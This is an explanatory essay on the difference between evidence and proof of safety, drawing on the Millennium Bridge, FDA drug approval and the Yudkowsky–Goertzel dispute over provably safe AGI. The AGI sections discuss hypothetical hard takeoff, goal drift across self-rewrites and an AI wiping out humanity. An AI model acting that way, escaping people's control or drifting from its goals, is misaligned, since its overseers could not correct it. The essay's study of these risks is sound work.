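# Evidence and proof of safety in new technologies, and whether AGI needs a different standard

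## What separates evidence of safety from proof of safety?

Evidence of safety comes from tests, trials and experience using a technology. A proof of safety is a deduction that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement if stated assumptions hold. Medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and particle colliders all came into use based on tests, scientific theory and specialists' judgement, without prior mathematical proof that they would do no serious harm.

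Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people think developers may build AGI on the same terms as earlier technologies. Others, including one side of a dispute in 2010, have argued that it needs far stronger assurance, perhaps proof. Deciding between these views requires being clear about what "proof" means. In everyday speech it covers anything convincing, and engineers say they are "proving" a bridge when they load it heavily to see whether it holds.

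### Three grounds for trusting a bridge

People may trust a bridge because someone has calculated that it will stand, because it has stood under test or in use, or because a competent engineer judges it sound. Trust in the London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, came to depend on all three.

The engineering firm Arup gave London's Millennium Bridge an unusually flat profile. Its suspension cables rise only 2.3 m over a centre span of 144 m, and their very high tension supplies most of the stiffness, as two of the firm's engineers explain in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. From the stiffness, the weight of the deck and an assumed crowd, the designers could deduce how far the deck would move. The deduction held for vertical movement, which stayed within the limits of good practice on the opening day, 10 June 2000, when up to 100,000 people crossed, as many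 as 2,000 at once. But the deck swayed sideways so much that walkers clutched the balustrades, and the bridge closed two days later.

The problem with the London Millennium Bridge was a wrong assumption about the load; nothing suggests an arithmetic error. A walker pushes sideways with roughly a tenth of the vertical force. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reports that before 2000, engineers assumed the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would have a negligible effect. Checking the calculations would not have exposed that mistake.

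To repair the bridge, Arup needed a quantity that nobody had measured, the sideways force of a walker on a moving deck. Its engineers had people walk over moving surfaces in two university laboratories, then sent crowds across the bridge itself, beginning with 100 people in July 2000. The average force turned out to be proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck:

F = K × V

where K is a constant. A force of this kind feeds energy into the motion, which is the reverse of what a damper does, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's own damping. In simplified form, if the bridge has damping c and carries N walkers, the sway dies out while N × K is less than c and grows once N × K is greater. An engineer who had watched the bridge carry small groups for years would have seen no sign of trouble. The Arup engineers drew that moral themselves: good performance below the critical load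 is no guide to performance above it.

Engineers then relied on calculation for the repair. When a rhythmic force of steady strength drives a simple structure at its natural frequency, the structure moves 1/(2δ) times as far as it would under a constant force of the same size. Here δ is the damping as a fraction of "critical" damping, the amount at which a displaced structure returns to rest without swinging past. Taylor (2002) puts δ at about 0.005 for the original bridge and 0.2 for the repaired one, which cuts the factor fortyfold, from 100 to 2.5. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people made four crossings, and the peak acceleration was 0.006 g, about forty-two times lower than the 0.25 g before the repair. The formula is too simple to justify expecting so close a match, because it assumes a force of steady strength, whereas the crowd's force had grown with the sway. Taylor also had an interest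 in a good result, since his company supplied the new dampers. Still, the bridge reopened on 22 February 2002, and the repair has remained effective.

Arup had to judge how large a crowd the repaired bridge should withstand. The crowd on opening day had peaked at 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. Arup designed for 2 because it expected the bridge to be popular, and its tests had shown that above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers get in one another's way and push less on the bridge. It also fitted a second set of dampers to limit vertical movement caused by crowds. Its engineers had no evidence of such movement, but other researchers believed they had found some.

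Engineers' judgement had been less reliable before the Millennium Bridge opened. Crowds had made a German footbridge sway sideways by 1972 and the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975, but practising bridge engineers did not know about the phenomenon. Belykh and colleagues now count at least 30 such bridges. They also dispute Arup's explanation that walkers drove the sway by falling into step with the deck. They argue that people walking out of step already add energy to the sway on average, and that any falling into step comes afterwards. The dampers work under either explanation, because Arup had measured the force that walkers exert and did not need to be right about why they exert it.

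### What a proof is about

The safe theorem in structural engineering holds that a structure will not collapse under a given load if an engineer can find at least one pattern of internal forces that balances the load and nowhere exceeds what the material can bear. The engineer doesn't need to know which pattern the real structure adopts. But the theorem assumes that the material yields gradually instead of snapping, that movements stay small, and that parts do not buckle. *Plastic Limit Analysis*, a university lecture from BME, includes examples in which the theorem fails. People find out whether the steel on a particular site yields or snaps by pulling samples of it apart.

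A theorem about a bridge is a theorem about a model of the bridge. Applying it to the physical bridge requires assumptions about loads and materials, and those assumptions rest on observation. Paulson (2025) makes the same point about physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Newton proved propositions about a mathematical model, but only observation could show how well the model fit the planets.

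In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing that program verification is impossible in principle because a program runs on a physical computer, and a proof about the program in the abstract cannot guarantee what the computer will do. Paulson answers that this counts only against the view that proof makes testing unnecessary. Hardly anyone who verifies software holds that view. The developers of seL4, for example, an operating-system kernel with a proof of all its functions, still test its speed and the code that the proof assumes is correct.

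A proof also needs a specification, the precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and the people who write specifications leave things out. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of AGI, takes its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his cipher was as hard as factoring a very large number, which cryptographers assume, but have not proved, to be hard. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the cipher much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's deduction was still valid, but his formal requirement had not covered this kind of attack. Proofs can also contain errors. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof;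 in 2009 others showed how to break the scheme, and the proof turned out to have a mistake in it.

MIRI concludes that nobody could call an AGI "provably" safe in the strongest sense, because the specification might miss something people care about and the proof might contain an error. It also thinks that specifying good conduct for an AGI is much harder than specifying security or safety for other computer systems, because it involves a good deal of philosophy. MIRI still wants proofs because they bring precision. A proof covers every case in the model, not just those somebody has tested, so a proof about a bridge can cover loads the bridge has never carried.

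### Why engineers rely on the past

Every assumption that connects a model to a real bridge depends on induction, the inference from what people have observed to what they have not. For example, engineers expect a new length of steel to bear a load because steel of the same grade has borne it before. In 1739 David Hume argued that no reasoning can justify this step. *The Problem of Induction* (Henderson) reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because appealing to induction's past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume did not advise people to stop using induction. He thought they expect flame to be hot out of custom, a natural instinct that argument neither produces nor prevents.

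Philosophers have no agreed reply to Hume's problem of induction, but several have offered reasons why a builder may still rely on experience. P. F. Strawson held that "being reasonable" means fitting one's beliefs to the number and variety of favourable cases. Critics object that following the usual standards does not make a conclusion likely to be true. Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but defended induction on practical grounds, because it will work if any method of prediction does. Karl Popper denied that science uses induction, since scientists make conjectures and try to refute them, but someone choosing between two untried designs, neither of them refuted, still wants to know which has better support. Reichenbach's defence is probably closest to engineering practice, since a builder who distrusts all experience of steel has nothing better to consult. Hume's problem applies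 equally to every technology, so it is not by itself a reason to hold AGI to a stricter standard than a footbridge.

The future resembles the past only in some respects. In Henderson's example, someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far can't conclude from this that they will be under 40 on the next. Engineers have written rules for when they can extrapolate from past results. Highways England's *Load testing for bridge assessment* (2019), a British standard, lets them extrapolate from a light test load to behaviour near collapse only if they can determine the materials and connections, and earlier tests to destruction on similar bridges have established a pattern. In *Load Rating Reinforced Concrete Bridges without Plans*, Lequesne and Collins accept years of trouble-free service as good evidence about a bridge in sound condition, but not on its own if traffic is going to increase,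 or if the bridge has details prone to metal fatigue or shows critical deterioration.

Testing can be dangerous. TRB's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* records bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France that collapsed during load tests. Highways England requires engineers to clear everyone from a bridge and the area beneath it before a proving test. They must also inspect the bridge often afterwards, because the test may cause hidden damage that later makes it collapse under ordinary traffic.

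### How much is enough, and who has to show it

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting roughly how many houses burn down in a year. Counting doesn't work for a single bridge or an event that has never happened, so an expert may instead give a subjective probability, which is a number for how likely they think the event is. Many figures in engineering combine observation with judgement. Lequesne and Collins cite a calculation for a well-maintained concrete bridge in which the probability of failure falls from about 0.006 at construction to 0.001 after 50 years. The analysts assumed a range of possible strengths and how likely each was, then ruled out the weakest because a bridge that weak would already have failed. The result therefore depends on evidence from the bridge's years of service and on a starting assumption that is partly a matter of judgement.

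The standard of evidence is how strong the grounds for safety must be before a technology may be built or used. The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that the technology is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous. "Proof" has its legal sense here, so evidence can meet the burden. Eighteen American states told Lequesne and Collins that they had a total of more than 25,000 bridges with no surviving plans. Under the American bridge manual, a concrete bridge with unknown details needs no posted weight restriction if it has carried normal traffic for an appreciable period and shows no distress. In effect, the burden falls on whoever wants to restrict the old bridge, whereas the designer of a new bridge must show that it is safe.

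Developers often present their reasons for believing a system is safe as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case can combine calculation, tests and judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries later adopted it, and more recently the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The word "acceptably" leaves the standard of evidence open, so readers cannot tell how strong a safety case is just from knowing that one exists.

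### The argument from precedent

The case for developing AGI on the old terms is an argument from precedent:

1. Earlier technologies had no proof of safety.
2. It was reasonable to proceed with them.
3. AGI is like them in the relevant respects.
4. So it is reasonable to proceed with AGI.

This is itself an induction from technologies already in use to one that is not, and it depends mostly on the claim about "relevant respects" in premise 3. Premise 1 is ambiguous. If "proof" means certainty about the physical object, the premise is true of everything ever built, and no sensible critic could demand such a proof of AGI. If it means a deduction about a model, the premise needs qualifying, because the designers of the Millennium Bridge had such deductions, some of them good. Even if the premises are true, they could at most justify proceeding with AGI on comparable evidence, because the earlier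 technologies lacked proof but had a great deal of other support.

Precedent can also support the other side. Feakins and colleagues set out the reasoning for AI safety cases in similar steps: safety-critical industries use safety cases, those industries' methods carry over to AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. They add that the precedent lends no support if developers adopt the name without the methods. In their account, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the safety argument.

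Premise 1 is historical. It depends on the grounds on which regulators approve medicines and operators run aircraft, reactors and spacecraft, and on what formal proof has achieved where engineers have used it. The origin of the demand for a proof of AGI's safety is also relevant, because it shows what the people who made the demand meant by "proof". Premise 2 depends on how much safety testing can establish, and its hardest cases are experiments that might have harmed everyone. Premise 3 depends on whether AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that matter. Even if it does, the alternative to the conclusion is unclear until we know whether anyone could prove an AGI safe, because requiring a proof that nobody can give amounts to a ban. Premises 2 and 3 are both affected by how much evidence a risk to everyone should require. We can test whether AGI really has support comparable to that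 of earlier technologies by looking at what AI developers and governments accept today. The dispute over the conclusion is whether AGI should face a different standard.

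## How did the demand for proof of AGI's safety arise?

The demand came mainly from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit now called MIRI, and particularly from its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2005 he asked for a proof that an AGI which rewrites its own program would keep its original goals, a narrower demand than a proof that it would do no harm. In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had worked with the institute, attacked the much broader claim, which he had met among its staff and supporters, that AGI without a proof of safety would very probably wipe out humanity.

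### A proof that goals will last

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the worry about self-rewriting programs to I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be intelligent enough to make themselves more intelligent, then find further improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence, a process he called the intelligence explosion. If people cannot intervene during this process, the goals the machine ends up with depend on every rewrite.

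Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message from January 2005, divided the task into four problems. FAI stands for Friendly AI, the institute's term for an AGI whose goals are good for people. Designers must specify a class of invariants, which are properties that a self-improving system can provably keep through all its rewrites. They must design a system that proves it keeps one of these invariants. They also need a formally checked way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and they must intend something good. The proof could be conditional. Yudkowsky's example was a proof that the system is stable if no contradiction follows from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

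A proof that an AI will keep its goals doesn't show that the goals are good. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI trained to make people smile may end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and it could do so without its goal ever changing.

Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proof in another message, from September 2005, which MIRI later quoted. He compared the AGI's rewrites to the design of a processor chip. No known algorithm could prove a chip design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but if people supply the intermediate results, a computer can verify the whole proof. He valued this kind of proof because its steps cannot fail independently, so if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not think this made the result certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

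Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an AGI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive all of them is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. After ten rewrites the chance is still 99%, but it drops below half at the 693rd. For a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000, each rewrite could go wrong only about once in a million times. Now suppose that the AGI proves each rewrite sound, and that there is a 0.1% chance of a fault common to all the proofs, perhaps in the axioms or in the program that checks them. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance that every rewrite is sound is 99.9%, the same as for a single rewrite, because the doubt counts only once.

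The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be reversed. But mistakes would probably share causes. An AGI that has made 1,000 sound changes is probably good at making them, so its next change deserves more trust than its first. If a single hidden flaw determined whether every rewrite succeeded, an AGI without proofs would also have a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals. The AGI or its operators might also detect a bad rewrite and reverse it. Proofs can also fail independently of one another if faulty hardware corrupts individual checks.

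An AGI also has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons by the same rules, because a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* lists this "Löbian obstacle" among the problems that arise in its simplified models of self-modifying AI. Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason to want proofs for an AGI that rewrites itself thousands of times without supervision, but it has little bearing on one that does not rewrite itself.

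### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a time, and in 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. When he described his AGI work on his blog in 2010, commenters told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He replied that October with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

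Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design, or something closely analogous, is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he had seen no argument that it was likely to. He complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. His best guess was that it meant the AGI's safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable, and he wondered whether that party would be the great majority of scientists or the institute itself.

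Since he could find no clear argument for the Scary Idea in writing, Goertzel put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself repeatedly and becomes massively more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
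4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection that discourages harming other beings. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed over time, already take several forms, and will probably keep changing with technology. He considered a hard takeoff possible but could not estimate the odds. He thought one very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on whether a takeoff would end badly if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but had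 not been proven so. He expected experiments with early AGIs to show researchers which features matter.

The history of human values is weak evidence about an AGI, because only humans have held those values so far. Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress matters more, because the pace of progress determines whether anyone will have time to experiment. He mostly said that he did not know how likely a takeoff was or how it would turn out. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that disaster is highly likely, but it gives no reason to think disaster unlikely. He in effect placed the burden of proof on the people who predicted catastrophe.

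### Doubts about proof, and another plan

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. The proofs would be about mathematical computers, whereas real computers obey the laws of physics. Scientists have at times radically revised their understanding of those laws, and another revision might make a proof irrelevant. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating it. But this objection applies to every proof about a physical object, including an engineer's deductions about a bridge. It is an objection to claims of certainty, and Yudkowsky had not claimed certainty in 2005.

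Goertzel's worry about goals is harder to answer. Even if someone proved that a certain kind of AGI always achieves its goal, people might not know how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough for the proof to apply. He thought that people grasp their own values mostly through practice and empathy, and that an AGI would learn them best by dealing with people in real life, which makes guarantees difficult. Yudkowsky's 2005 list had included the same problem, described as translating a human intention into an invariant. Yudkowsky hoped for a formal method of doing this, but Goertzel expected none to work.

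Goertzel still suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience and his own designs. One of these, GOLEM, seemed to him a possible path to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. Even if he is right, unpredictability does not rule out every useful proof. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program will only make legal moves without being able to predict which moves it will make.

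He proposed that researchers build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI. Humanity, knowing far more than anyone did in 2010, would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

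Goertzel acknowledged that believers in the Scary Idea could not accept this plan, because they thought an early system might take off while researchers were still studying it. He did not discuss another weakness, which is that the plan relies on humanity being able to pause, yet he says in the same essay that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGIs, and about the people who would die of diseases that a delayed AGI might have cured.

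### The missing argument

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) returned to the essay in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a written exchange that ran from January to March. Luke Muehlhauser was by then the institute's executive director. Goertzel told him that Michael Anissimov, a longtime staff member, had promised a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but had not produced it. Others had told Goertzel that he would find the argument implicit in Yudkowsky's blog if he studied it long enough.

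Goertzel also described a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute gave to a class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon answered that the risk was still above zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. The account is Goertzel's paraphrase, and Muehlhauser sympathised only if Goertzel was remembering correctly.

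Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was only an intuition. On 11 March Muehlhauser granted that the idea was common at the institute and that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. By "formal" he meant as careful as good analytic philosophy, not necessarily mathematical. He promised to try to formalise the arguments, then write up those for whatever he still believed. His recent paper with Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy everything people value, which Goertzel thought almost too obvious to dispute.

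Muehlhauser's admission means that people at the institute had been more confident than their published arguments justified. The Scary Idea may still be true, and Goertzel conceded that he had no rigorous argument for his own belief that a highly intelligent system would drift away from a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse.

Critics still make Goertzel's complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to people who say that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. They object that there is "no standard argument to respond to", though they note that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had recently published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reviewed that book and concluded, in the words of his title, that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

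### What MIRI said it meant

The institute, by then called MIRI, published its post on the limits of proof in October 2013. MIRI explained that a proof raises confidence in an AGI without guaranteeing its safety. It summed up its message by saying that an AGI proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

The second sentence goes further than the Scary Idea, in which Goertzel had called disaster only "highly likely". MIRI supported the first sentence well with cases from cryptography, but its only argument for the second was that Friendly AI is very complex. MIRI also stressed that the whole world is at stake. That is a good reason to want as much confidence as possible, but it doesn't show that every AGI without a proof will fail.

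In a note to the post, MIRI said that it did not expect to verify an entire AGI. It might be that only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be built so that designers could prove things about it. Similarly, in *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, MIRI is willing to accept occasional mistakes in an AGI's speech synthesis, but wants strong assurance about the AGI's core decision-making, including the part that approves changes to its program.

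The 2013 note also defended Yudkowsky against the charge that he wanted a "provably friendly" AGI, suggesting that he had probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, which would not directly establish how it would behave in the physical world. A year later MIRI added some passages that a reader had found. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he wrote that the only route he could see to Friendly AI was a mind able to modify itself in provably correct, or at least provably noncatastrophic, ways. It is therefore understandable that some readers thought he was demanding a proof of safety. That he could see no other route in 2008 is only weak evidence that none exists.

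### Two claims that the dispute ran together

Some people in this dispute predicted that catastrophe would be likely if developers built AGI without a proof. Others proposed a rule that developers ought not to build it without one. People often switched between the prediction and the rule as they argued.

A person can accept the rule and reject the prediction. If an unproven AGI had a one in twenty chance of killing everyone, it would probably not do so, but many people would still refuse to switch it on. Someone could also accept the prediction but reject the rule, for example because they believe that less careful developers will build AGI anyway, or that humanity is even more likely to destroy itself without AGI's help. Goertzel rejected the prediction, but he did suspect that advanced AGI was humanity's best hope of surviving the century.

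In Goertzel's story about Rutgers, Salamon starts with the prediction and falls back on the rule when he presses her. He called this intellectually dishonest, but he blurred the same distinction. He told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. By that standard, a 30% chance of destroying humanity would be no reason to stop. Few people would accept those odds, and he gave no argument for accepting them.

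The prediction alone does not justify the rule, which also depends on how bad extinction would be compared with the good that AGI might do, and on what happens if one careful developer holds back while others go ahead. "Better safe than sorry" is a reason for caution, but very thorough testing might be cautious enough. Someone who demands proof has to argue that no weaker evidence could make the risk small enough. Yudkowsky's point about ten thousand steps is such an argument for an AGI that keeps rewriting itself.

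The argument from precedent is mainly an objection to the rule. It counts against the prediction only to the extent that AGI resembles the earlier technologies.

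## On what grounds are medicines approved?

Regulators approve a medicine once trials in people show that it works and they judge that its benefits outweigh its harms. They approve it without proof that it is harmless, and all drugs have side effects. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision. In February 2026, its leaders cut the number of major trials it normally expects from two to one.

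### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Developers first test a compound on cells and animals to learn what it does and at what dose it becomes poisonous. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that also covers computer models and organ chips (small devices containing living cells). According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the rule adds no new testing requirements, and the FDA still thinks animal studies may matter where harm arises from interactions between organs.

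Before giving the drug to anyone, the developer must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them and can block the trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Trials then expose more people at each phase. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives these typical figures:

| Stage | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
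|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, healthy or ill | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| Phase 4 (after approval) | Several thousand patients | – | – |

In phase 1, researchers look for the dose people can tolerate and for immediate side effects. They will probably miss anything uncommon or slow to develop. Phase 2 adds safety data from people who have the disease, but the FDA considers these trials too small to show whether a drug helps. In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. This phase supplies most of the safety data, but even a trial of 3,000 patients may not reveal a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, or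 one that takes ten years to appear. Doctors and researchers have to find those after approval, when the drug also reaches people the trials may have left out, such as pregnant women.

Multiplying the pass rates for the three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30) shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Developers had promising laboratory results for nearly all 100, so the figure shows how poorly theory and animal tests predict what a drug will do in people. It does not measure danger, since some drugs fail because they do too little good or because the money runs out.

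### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A 1938 law required American companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could sell the drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period.

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, the drug had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children before birth, leaving many with severely shortened arms and legs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly turned down the application to sell it because she found the safety data inadequate. She did not know that it caused malformations, but she could keep it off the market because the applicant had to show that it was safe.

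Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required the FDA's positive approval before a drug could be sold, generally required the consent of people in trials, and required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The effectiveness requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and would have passed a trial of its effectiveness in adults who were not pregnant.

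FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reprints the legal definition of substantial evidence, which is "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The definition does not specify a probability. For decades the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two successful trials, but in 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

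### One trial or two?

By convention, a trial succeeds if its result is so favourable that a drug with no effect would do as well by luck at most 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided significance level of 0.025. The chance that a useless drug passes two independent trials is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

Of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one trial and about six would pass two. Prasad and Makary (2026) cited the same figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when they announced that the FDA would now require only one pivotal trial (a trial on which approval mainly rests) by default, along with confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They argued that two trials made sense when developers knew little about how their drugs worked, but that laboratories can now trace a drug's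 effects in detail. They added that a pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second trial for reasons such as a vague drug mechanism or a flaw in the first trial.

The figure of 0.025 is the chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. Patients would rather know the chance that a drug which has passed is useless, and that depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter phase 3, 300 of them work, and each working drug has a 90% chance of passing a trial. After one trial, 270 working drugs and about 18 useless ones will have passed, so roughly 6% of the drugs that pass are useless. Requiring a second trial would remove nearly all the useless drugs, but also another 27 that work. If only 100 of the 1,000 work, 90 of them pass one trial along with about 23 useless drugs, and the share of useless drugs among those that pass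 rises to 20%.

Prasad and Makary's argument therefore holds only if laboratory science has raised the share of drugs that work. The FDA's pass rates provide limited support for this, since most drugs that reach phase 3 still fail there.

In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on this problem. The FDA warns that a single trial at the 0.025 level may let through too many ineffective drugs when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. It offers developers two main ways to rely on one trial. They can add strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or they can run one "highly persuasive" trial, with a broad range of patients and an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, and support it with early-phase results. The multiplication above assumes that the two trials share no flaws. The FDA points out that two identical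 trials may share one, so two different trials can be more convincing.

The new default changes practice less than it might seem. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 one was the most common number of studies supporting an approval. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 were approved on evidence from a single trial. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the policy mainly alters the balance of power. Companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough, and now the FDA has to tell them if it wants a second.

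Several former officials disliked how Prasad and Makary had made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who called it "very dangerous" for two people to transform drug review through a two-page editorial. He wanted to know what data they had used and whom they had consulted. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer centre, named the policy and the way it became public among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors that Prasad and Makary wanted to consider reasonable, but noted that they had given no details of their plans for monitoring drugs after approval. The June draft partly meets Pitts's demand for an explanation, though the FDA still labelled it "not for implementation" in late August.

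The consumer group Public Citizen doubts that the FDA applies any standard consistently. *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from its newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, cites the March 2026 approval of leucovorin for a rare neurological condition, based on published case reports and the FDA's own literature review. If that account is right, the approval met neither the old default nor the new one.

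For safety, the more serious worry about dropping the second trial is that fewer people take a drug before it goes on sale. Harpreet Singh, a former division director at the FDA, told BioSpace that for conditions like diabetes, which affect very many people, even one large trial may not capture all the benefits and risks. According to the FDA's draft, a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe, and the agency may then need a larger or additional trial.

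### Where judgement enters

The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks in the use described on its label. A drug that damages the nerves may be acceptable for an otherwise fatal cancer but not for headaches. No formula determines how much harm a given benefit justifies. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the FDA rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab for one group of patients partly because it delayed the disease's progress only modestly relative to its added toxicity.

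Officials can also disagree about the same evidence. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, Makary and Prasad insisted that uniQure run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery for some patients, before applying for approval. After both men left, the FDA, under Prasad's successor Karim Mikhail, decided that the existing data were enough for a review. The company applied in September 2026.

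To help with such decisions, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public and vote on it, although the agency need not follow the vote. Public Citizen complains that the FDA has recently avoided these meetings. In BioSpace's *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*, Mikhail complains instead that patients speak at these meetings only after the trials are over, when they can no longer influence which outcomes researchers measure. He wants patients to help define the balance of benefit and risk from early in a drug's development, because they have the disease.

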